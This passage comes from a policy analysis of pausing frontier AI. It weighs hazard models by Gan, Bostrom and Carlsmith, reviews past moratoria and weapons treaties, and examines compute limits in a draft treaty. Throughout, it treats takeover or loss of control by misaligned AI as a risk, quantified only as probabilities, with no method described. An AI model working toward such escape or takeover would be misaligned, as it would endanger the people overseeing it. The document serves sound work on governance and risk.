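If the monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard of H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, Gan's scenario takes 18 months and has a cumulative hazard of 1.39, so the probability of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous, and what is learned that year cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The total hazard is then 0.51, which lowers the probability to 40 per cent.

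Gan assumed, rather than found, that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk. He took both percentages from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose 0.086 so that the equation would lead from one to the other. The group's 40 per cent was for a case with government limits on each company's risk, which Gan represented as a 12-month pause. He calls the calibration illustrative, and writes in a companion paper that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The starting risk is just as uncertain. He cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

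### When a month of delay pays

The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), gives a condition that does not depend on these particular numbers. Let A be the cumulative hazard still to come, m the safety knowledge gained in a month of pausing, and w the monthly hazard during the pause. If development afterwards follows the same path as before, a pause lowers the total risk when m × A is greater than w, meaning that what researchers learn protects people from more danger than they face while waiting.

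At the start of Gan's scenario, m × A is about 0.119 and w is about 0.002, so a month's pause is well worthwhile. The advantage disappears at month 15.9 of the 18, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. If the laboratory moves its research computers to safety work during the pause, it learns about twice as fast, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computers to customers, pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8. If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and a pause at any date only adds exposure.

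The same arithmetic shows how going slowly without learning does harm. If a cumulative hazard of 1.39 comes half from states and half from steps, halving the speed doubles the state half to 1.39 and leaves the step half at 0.69. The probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 87 per cent.

Gan's late cut-off also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when AI reaches the top of his scale, because a controlled AI of that quality could help make its successors safe. If the danger continued beyond that point, a late pause would be worth more.

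The best time to pause also depends on how safety research works. If research productivity stays constant, a 12-month pause in the scenario works best at the very beginning, cutting the risk from 75 to 15 per cent when the laboratory switches its research computers to safety. Gan then assumed that safety research becomes three times as productive on the strongest models, and that half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful later. The best starting date moved to month 9.2, but pausing then left a risk of 27 per cent, only slightly lower than the 30 per cent left by a pause at the start. In this scenario, pausing at all matters far more than choosing the best month.

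### Should a cautious society grow more slowly?

Economists have asked a similar question about whole economies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reviews several of their models before adding his own.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that faster growth could make humanity safer in the long run. In his model, as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and become more willing to pay for safety. He argued that humanity is now in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth raises the risk in the near term but shortens this period. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner later separated risk that builds up over time from risk that builds up with progress. Acceleration reduces the first kind, because a society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, but not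 the second.

The argument is sound for growth across the whole economy, provided that societies spend their new wealth on safety. It gives much less support to speeding up AI alone, which would bring the dangerous developments sooner without first making societies rich enough to pay for protection.

Charles Jones (2024) imagined a planner who must choose when to switch off an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Suppose consumption grows by 10 per cent a year while the AI runs, the risk is 1 per cent a year, and a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in it. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as 10 per cent of a year's consumption is worth more than 1 per cent of a year of life, so the planner should stop when a year of life has become worth ten times its consumption.

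How soon this happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra goods. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, it takes 40 years, and the planner accepts a cumulative extinction risk of 33 per cent. If satisfaction levels off faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), it takes about four and a half years and the accepted risk is about 4 per cent. Jones found this sensitivity too, and also found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI reduces ordinary deaths, since the planner is then weighing lives saved against lives risked. However, the yearly risk in his model never falls, so the model leaves out the main reason for a temporary pause, that AI might be safer later.

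Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) modeled how fast industries should adopt a transformative technology while society is still learning how harmful it is. If an industry cannot easily return to its old methods after a disaster, gradual adoption is best because waiting gives society time to learn about the harm. When the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. This supports restraint in using a technology, which a government can impose without stopping research.

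### What people now alive stand to lose

Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. He estimates that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the probability that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

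The limit is so high mostly because of the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. The calculation also covers only a choice between launching now and never launching.

When waiting makes a launch safer, the starting risk matters less than how fast it falls. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the launch risk by more than the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. This ignores the small value of the waiting period itself. Bostrom's figure of 40 years implies a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent, so at a launch risk of 50 per cent, the risk would have to fall by more than 1.25 percentage points that year. Most of his optimal delays are less than ten years. The longest are for moderate rates of safety progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait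 unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) similarly weighs the risk of launching AGI against other dangers to humanity. It shows that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

Bostrom prefers to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can test the finished system. It might progress rapidly for weeks or months, then somewhat more slowly for about a year. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is also best to speed up beforehand. This conflicts with the early pause in Gan's basic scenario. The disagreement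 depends on how much better safety research becomes when the dangerous system is available to study, which nobody has established.

In the model, the best delay differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Bostrom also accounts for people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and for them the best delay is longer.

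The largest omission in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. In the forum version, Bostrom acknowledges that he set aside the analysis that includes them, and that a complete judgement would have to consider other important factors. His 2003 work showed that when future generations are counted, very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as mostly favouring haste and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

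### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for delay in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint". His argument is that safety research takes time, and if developers build a new generation of AI before they have had time to make it safe, humanity may be killed or lose control of its future. He adds that anyone who finds this situation realistic but still rejects restraint is in effect planning to die in it. He therefore wants people to start building the ability to slow or stop AI development now, so that they can use it if the evidence of danger grows.

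Carlsmith accepts Bostrom's point that waiting does harm, but estimates less of it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent. He puts the existential risk from everything other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if a safe superintelligence eliminated both, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 percentage points, for someone concerned mainly with humanity's whole future, and 1 percentage point, for someone concerned with people now alive. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for at least a few years.

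He suspects that Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high, and for short delays he is right. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or just under 0.8 per cent of the population. The 2.5 per cent is an average over people's remaining lives. Most of those deaths are decades away, so a constant rate overstates how many people would die during a pause of a year or two.

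If superintelligence had a 75 per cent chance of going well and would then prevent half of all deaths at once, each year of delay would lead to about 23 million deaths on average. A year's delay would save about as many lives on average if it lowered the risk of superintelligence killing all 8 billion people by 0.3 percentage points. But the people who died because of the delay would die whether or not the catastrophe would have happened, and some of them would have been willing to take the risk.

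People would also lose ordinary services. One of Gan's policies gives all computing to safety for a year, then repeats the original development path and gives the spare capacity to safety. This reduces the probability of catastrophe to 8 per cent, even with safety research less productive than in his main scenario. But customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of their value over five years. With his fitted productivity, they lose 4.1 per cent under a gentler version with seven and a half months of initial learning.

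These drawbacks limit how cautious Carlsmith is willing to be. He criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how fast it was falling, or who would resume only after a formal proof of safety. If the risk from AI is 1 per cent, a delay can reduce it by at most one percentage point. Ten years of background risk at 0.1 per cent a year would cancel out that reduction. The background risk could also rise during a pause, for instance if existing AI models helped more people to make biological weapons.

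### The overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused inputs that builds up during a pause, as factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these inputs at once, and capabilities that would have arrived over several years might arrive within months. People would have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems or learn from their failures.

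Two well-documented trends are behind this worry. The compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures that Gan cites. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If both trends continued through a two-year pause, developers would end it with 16 times the compute and methods 8 times as efficient, a combined factor of 128. For a three-month pause, the combined factor would be less than two.

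Those rates come from years when companies were racing, and a pause would weaken the reasons to race. Researchers also need a great deal of compute to test new methods, so Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause reduces work on capabilities and the compute available for experiments. Chip purchases might slow less, because companies could still sell access to existing models. No long pause in frontier AI has ended, so nobody has seen how large an overhang would be.

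Developers also need not use the whole overhang at once. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that restarts a year late can follow its original path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. It can spend the rest on safety, which turns the overhang into an advantage. But somebody would have to enforce the original pace after the pause, when exceeding it would be most rewarding.

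In Gan's equation, step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, so one leap is exactly as dangerous as ten small steps over the same distance with the same safety knowledge. The equation therefore cannot test the view of people who worry about overhangs, who believe a leap is more dangerous because nobody can correct mistakes along the way. felipecalerof concludes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that slowdowns should target the critical range of capabilities, where efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. A pause long before that range could build up an overhang that moves developers through it faster.

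### How much time could restraint buy?

Better methods also limit how long a pause can last. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith therefore thinks that controls on compute could hold for at least a few years, but doubts that they could hold for decades. It would take a surveillance apparatus that he finds "extremely scary in itself" to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was improving the methods in secret.

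It therefore matters how the time is used. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, doubt that people can make superintelligence safe at their present intelligence, and would use the delay to make people smarter. Carlsmith expects most biological methods of doing that to take more than a decade, longer than he expects a pause to last. He would rather have AI systems do much of the safety research. They work faster than people, but they have to be capable and keep running during the pause, which leaves some of the state hazard in place.

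Critics can also argue that restraint by careful developers lets careless or authoritarian ones gain on them, and that enforcing restraint worldwide would concentrate power. Carlsmith accepts that these dangers could outweigh the benefits of a particular pause, even if AI still posed a real risk.

The weakest part of his case is its assumption about the pace of safety research. He finds it easy to believe that a year of work would lower the risk by a percentage point, but he has no measurement to support this. That would mean removing only a fiftieth of the risk if it is 50 per cent, but a fifth if it is 5 per cent, and researchers might manage much less while the systems they most need to study do not yet exist. Carlsmith would therefore set safety standards for each new level of capability and keep comparing the benefits and drawbacks of further delay. Regulators who followed this advice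 would need to know how fast the risk was falling, and at present they would have to rely on expert judgement.

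## Have dangerous technologies been paused or banned before, and did it hold?

Evidence on whether a long pause in frontier AI would last has to come from other technologies. Since the 1970s, scientists have stopped their own experiments several times, and governments have withheld research funding and signed treaties banning whole classes of weapons. Some of these restraints held even though nobody was checking, while others were violated for years before outsiders found out. Comparing them requires knowing whom each one bound, what was monitored, how long it lasted and what happened.

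### Biologists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the product, recombinant DNA, inside gut bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

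The letter had no legal force and nobody inspected any laboratory, yet no scientist is known to have broken the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would need special containment laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

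The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. A year later a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as evidence grew that most of the work was harmless, but the framework stayed in place for decades. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace it with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes some of the paperwork for low-risk research.

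Berg's request was easy to follow because few laboratories had mastered the technique, the wait was short, and academics gain little from experiments that their colleagues would condemn on publication. The episode is good evidence that scientists can stop voluntarily for a few months. Because the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg's group had feared, it provides little evidence that stopping prevents disasters.

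In late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 leading flu scientists promised to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments considered what to do.

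The scientists' 60-day pause lasted a year, ending in January 2013. In March 2012, during the pause, the American government introduced a review of research that made certain dangerous agents more lethal or transmissible. If milder measures were not enough, officials could classify the research or end its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). A month after the pause ended, the government published two more sets of rules, which Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, described as a response to the controversy. Scientists who wanted American money for work on H5N1 or 14 other agents now faced extra requirements. Some advocates of tougher oversight were still unhappy, according to *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013).

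As far as anyone knows, the flu scientists kept their promise to pause their research. The pause gave officials time to write rules, but it didn't stop the spread of the knowledge that had caused the alarm. Both teams had finished the disputed experiments before the pause began, and journals published the results during it.

### Cutting off the money

Research on the H5N1 bird flu virus was one of the best-known cases of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH)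 later exempted some projects.

This pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department issued rules for deciding which experiments to fund. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the rules' principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger. By early 2023, the department had put only a handful of projects through that process.

The pause covered only federally funded research on three kinds of virus. Funders monitored it by reading grant proposals and progress reports, which works only if scientists recognise and report dangerous results. In 2021 NIH told Congress that one grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report promptly that an altered bat coronavirus made mice sicker than the original strain did. The experiment, carried out with the Wuhan Institute of Virology after the pause had ended, did not count as gain-of-function research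 under the official definition, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people. NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. The delay still shows the risk of relying on grantees to report their own results.

President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025, and the government replaced its earlier policies with a much broader one dated 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described it as the first explicit prohibition on "dangerous gain-of-function research". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm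 society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection and recreating an extinct agent. A footnote adds mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life.

Applicants must declare in writing whether their work might qualify. Each institution whose work might qualify appoints an official to certify the applications and a committee of at least five people to review them. Borderline projects go to a single independent federal body. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

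The independent body may also audit up to 25 per cent of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous. If audits were the only way to catch a false declaration, and every audit of one exposed it, the chance of detection would be at most one in four. To deter lying, the penalty would then have to be more than four times what a laboratory gained by it. Losing federal money for five years would probably be enough for most university laboratories. The bigger problem is that auditors may not be able to tell when a declaration is false, since so much depends on predicting what an experiment will do.

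Earlier American policies relied partly on lists of pathogens. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* described rules of September 2014 that covered 15. A list is easy to check but misses anything nobody thought to include, such as the altered bat viruses. The 2026 definition covers every agent but is harder to apply. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thought the policy might prove too permissive or too restrictive in practice, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. But Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, welcomed its coverage of experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

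As of early October 2026, the 2025 suspension is still in force and will remain so until agencies have issued their guidance, most of it due in mid-November, and the review bodies exist. Forty projects are on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Critics quoted there object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would hinder responses to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. One of the society's officers would rather fund safer facilities and training.

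The policy has no end date, but officials must review it at least every four years. It doesn't ban privately funded work, and such a ban would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded work each year, while companies that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar safeguards.

### The edited babies

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier after 2012. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already had laws against it, and China had official guidelines against it.

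In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Nobody had been monitoring fertility clinics for this. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none warned the public. Joy's hope that scientists would report their colleagues failed here even though conditions were nearly ideal. Most of those who knew disapproved and faced little danger for speaking out.

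A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing. A group of prominent scientists had also called for a formal global moratorium, but governments never agreed on one. In 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium while new companies were openly planning research on edited embryos.

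He Jiankui's experiment broke the norm against creating gene-edited babies, but no further births had been confirmed by 2025. A ban broken once has largely succeeded if the technology harms one family at a time, but it would have failed completely if the technology were a pathogen able to kill billions.

### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, but it expanded its weapons programme soon after signing, and the convention had no inspectors who might have detected this. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that used civilian work as cover.

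In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

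Former participants have said they believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had destroyed its weapons, but without inspections it could not prove this to a suspicious rival. States spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

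The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. States declare their weapons and relevant factories, and the OPCW, an international organisation in The Hague, inspects them. By July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. This is probably the most complete disarmament achieved by any treaty.

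Undeclared weapons are harder to find. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of hiding them can demand a challenge inspection at any site, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No state has ever made such a demand. The accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and can expect the accused state to demand an inspection in return. The accused state can also keep the inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, which leaves time to remove some kinds of evidence.

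Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017. This did not lead to a challenge inspection, which the treaty allows anywhere in a member state. The right to demand one may deter some cheating even when unused, but nobody can measure that effect, and the right is weaker in practice than in the treaty because states are afraid to use it.

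### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Originally, each state declared its nuclear material, and inspectors measured it, sealed containers and checked that no material was missing.

Iraq accepted these checks and passed them. Inspectors regularly visited the declared material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb at other sites and in nearby buildings that the inspectors did not enter. The scientists used large electromagnets, a method the Americans had tried in the 1940s and then abandoned, so few outsiders were looking for it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its leaders also began a crash programme to make a bomb from the safeguarded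 reactor fuel before inspectors could notice, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors given sweeping powers by a United Nations resolution uncovered the whole effort in 1991.

The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the right to request special inspections at undeclared sites but had not used it in Iraq. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a stronger, voluntary agreement. States that accept it must declare far more of their nuclear industry, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more locations, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium too small to clean away reliably. More than 140 states now have the protocol in force. Iran, one of the states that most worried the agency, stopped applying it in 2021.

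North Korea shows that detecting a violation isn't always enough to stop it. In 1992, measurements by the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had fourteen years' warning but found no effective response that they were willing to carry out.

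Safeguards have still achieved something. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. It is uncertain how much of the difference is due to inspections, because many countries also relied on American protection or decided that a bomb would cost too much.

### Listening for explosions

Nuclear tests are hard to hide. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the air, under water and in space, but its members could still test underground, and did so hundreds of times. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never legally taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

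The treaty's monitoring network runs anyway, with about nine tenths of its planned 337 facilities working. Some of its instruments detect vibrations in the ground or sound waves in the ocean and atmosphere, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. The network's designers aimed to detect an explosion of about one kilotonne anywhere on Earth.

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, an average of about 40 a year. In the thirty years since, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced any, on ten occasions. The monitoring network set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six North Korean tests. It cannot rule out very small explosions, which American officials have accused Russia and China of conducting. Inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

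States have largely respected a ban on nuclear tests that isn't yet law. The older nuclear powers could stop testing because they had data from hundreds of earlier tests and computers to simulate new ones. The three countries that tested anyway had done little or no testing before.

### The record side by side

| Restraint | Whom it bound | What anyone monitored | How long it lasted | What happened |
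|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Biologists everywhere, by request | Nothing formally | July 1974 to February 1975 | No known breach, and work resumed under safeguards |
| H5N1 pause | Flu scientists who volunteered | Nothing formally | January 2012 to January 2013 | No known breach, and work resumed under new funding rules |
| First US gain-of-function pause | Recipients of federal money | Grant proposals and reports | October 2014 to December 2017 | Work resumed after case-by-case review |
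| Renewed US restrictions | Recipients of federal money | Written declarations, with audits planned | Since May 2025, no end date | Forty projects on hold, wider effects unknown |
| Heritable gene editing | Scientists by custom, and by law in many countries | Very little | Since 2015, and earlier in some countries | One scientist broke it in 2018 and went to prison |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Member states | Nothing | Since 1975 | Large secret Soviet programme |
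| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member states | Declared weapons and factories | Since 1997 | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria used sarin |
| Nuclear safeguards | States that renounced nuclear weapons | Nuclear material, and more sites since 1997 | Since 1970 | Iraq cheated, North Korea left, most members complied |
| Comprehensive test ban | Signatories, though not yet in legal force | Ground, oceans and atmosphere | Since 1996 | Only three countries have announced tests |

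Restraint was easiest where few people could do the restricted work. A few dozen flu scientists could agree among themselves to pause their research, whereas any skilled embryologist with a willing clinic could have created gene-edited babies, as He Jiankui did. But small numbers don't guarantee compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention depended mostly on two superpowers, and one of them, the Soviet Union, violated it by secretly running an enormous weapons program.

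Whether a technology's inputs or effects are visible explains that difference better. The Soviet Union could hide a biological weapons programme inside a vaccine industry, but no country has hidden a full-sized nuclear test for long. Visibility also depends on where inspectors are allowed to look. The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's huge electromagnets because it was counting uranium at the sites Iraq had declared.

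Bans are also more likely to hold when countries give up less by complying. The states that have tested nuclear bombs since 1996 were those with the most left to learn from testing. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the CFC gases that were destroying the ozone layer, worked partly because industry could develop substitutes. It also had good monitoring. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

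The voluntary research pauses also had an expected end. Berg's colleagues were waiting for a conference and the flu scientists for new rules, so nobody had to give up a career. A pause with a clear end is probably easier to join, but it also succeeds more easily, because complying for seven months is much easier than complying for fifty years. The test ban, though, has no end date and has held better than most.

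### How far to trust the sample

These nine cases are too few to prove any rule. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so nine cases can't cover them all. Three of the cases also overlap, because they concern many of the same American-funded virologists. And a list of well-known cases leaves out technologies that people abandoned quietly.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, described dozens of technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, although many contemporaries thought them inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller's 10,000-megatonne bomb never got beyond a design. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Soviet officials cancelled an early national computer network. Maas later put his list at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed further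 analysis.

He argues that people underestimate how often dangerous technologies have been restrained because they remember the weapons that were built and mostly forget the ones that weren't. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. In some of his cases, the technology was in fact abandoned because of cost or doubts about feasibility, and in others because of infighting or diplomacy. He finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive.

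That small number matters most to anyone hoping to pause a technology. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and since nine countries have the bomb today, roughly three quarters of them ended without a lasting arsenal. But a government that considered a bomb and lost interest is weak evidence that a government that badly wants one can be stopped. Some of his other explanations are disputable. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to petrol cars seeming more masculine and better suited to touring, though weak batteries may explain it just as well.

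Secrecy biases the record in the other direction, by making broken bans look as if they held. In 1988 much of the world could still believe that the Soviet Union was honouring the Biological Weapons Convention, which it was secretly violating. A lack of known violations is strong evidence of compliance only if outsiders would probably have detected cheating. If there is an even chance that some state is breaking a ban, and outsiders would have only a 20 per cent chance of discovering it, finding nothing lowers the chance that somebody is cheating only from 50 to 44 per cent. With monitors who would catch 90 per cent of violations, finding nothing lowers it to 9 per cent.

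Maas expects AI to be harder to restrain than most of his cases. The technologies that states dropped on their own often took a long time to develop, with an uncertain reward and no profits along the way. Often a single institution controlled them, or the public disliked them. He thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI, and that AI also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. He supports restraint only as a backup strategy worth studying.

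Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, draws more hope from the same history. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he cites the arms treaties and the Montreal Protocol as partial precedents for the measures involved, but concedes that applying them to AI would not be easy. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI, and the same improvements make AI both more useful and more dangerous. He also contrasts a CFC market of around $10 billion with the $4 trillion stock value of the chip designer Nvidia. That ratio of 400 exaggerates the gap because it compares sales with share value, and Scher puts the gap at roughly thirtyfold.

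He sees one difference that favours restraint. A country that builds nuclear weapons gains an advantage over its rivals, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, so a state that understood this would have no reason to cheat. The Soviet programme is a reason not to rely on that. Its scientists kept working on smallpox and plague, which could have spread back to their own country, for years after their government had promised to stop.

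## What would have to be monitored to halt frontier AI?

A ban on advanced AI needs limits that inspectors can check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full set in November 2025, in a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until people could build it safely, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty today, and suggest that governments could approach it in stages.

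### What the draft treaty would restrict

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but could carry out smaller ones freely. People could keep using existing models. The ceiling is low by recent standards, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, took roughly four and five times as much, respectively. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

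Frontier training runs now far exceed the ceiling. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian told Nautilus in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's H100, the draft's reference chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, and might manage half of that in practice. If Astra's chips were no faster, five months of training would come to about 6.5 × 10^26 operations, or 650 times the ceiling.

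The draft would also ban any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take four years to reach the ceiling, so their owner could not easily exceed it. But they would take only two weeks to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which a training run needs approval. The owner of a legal cluster could therefore carry out medium-sized runs in secret.

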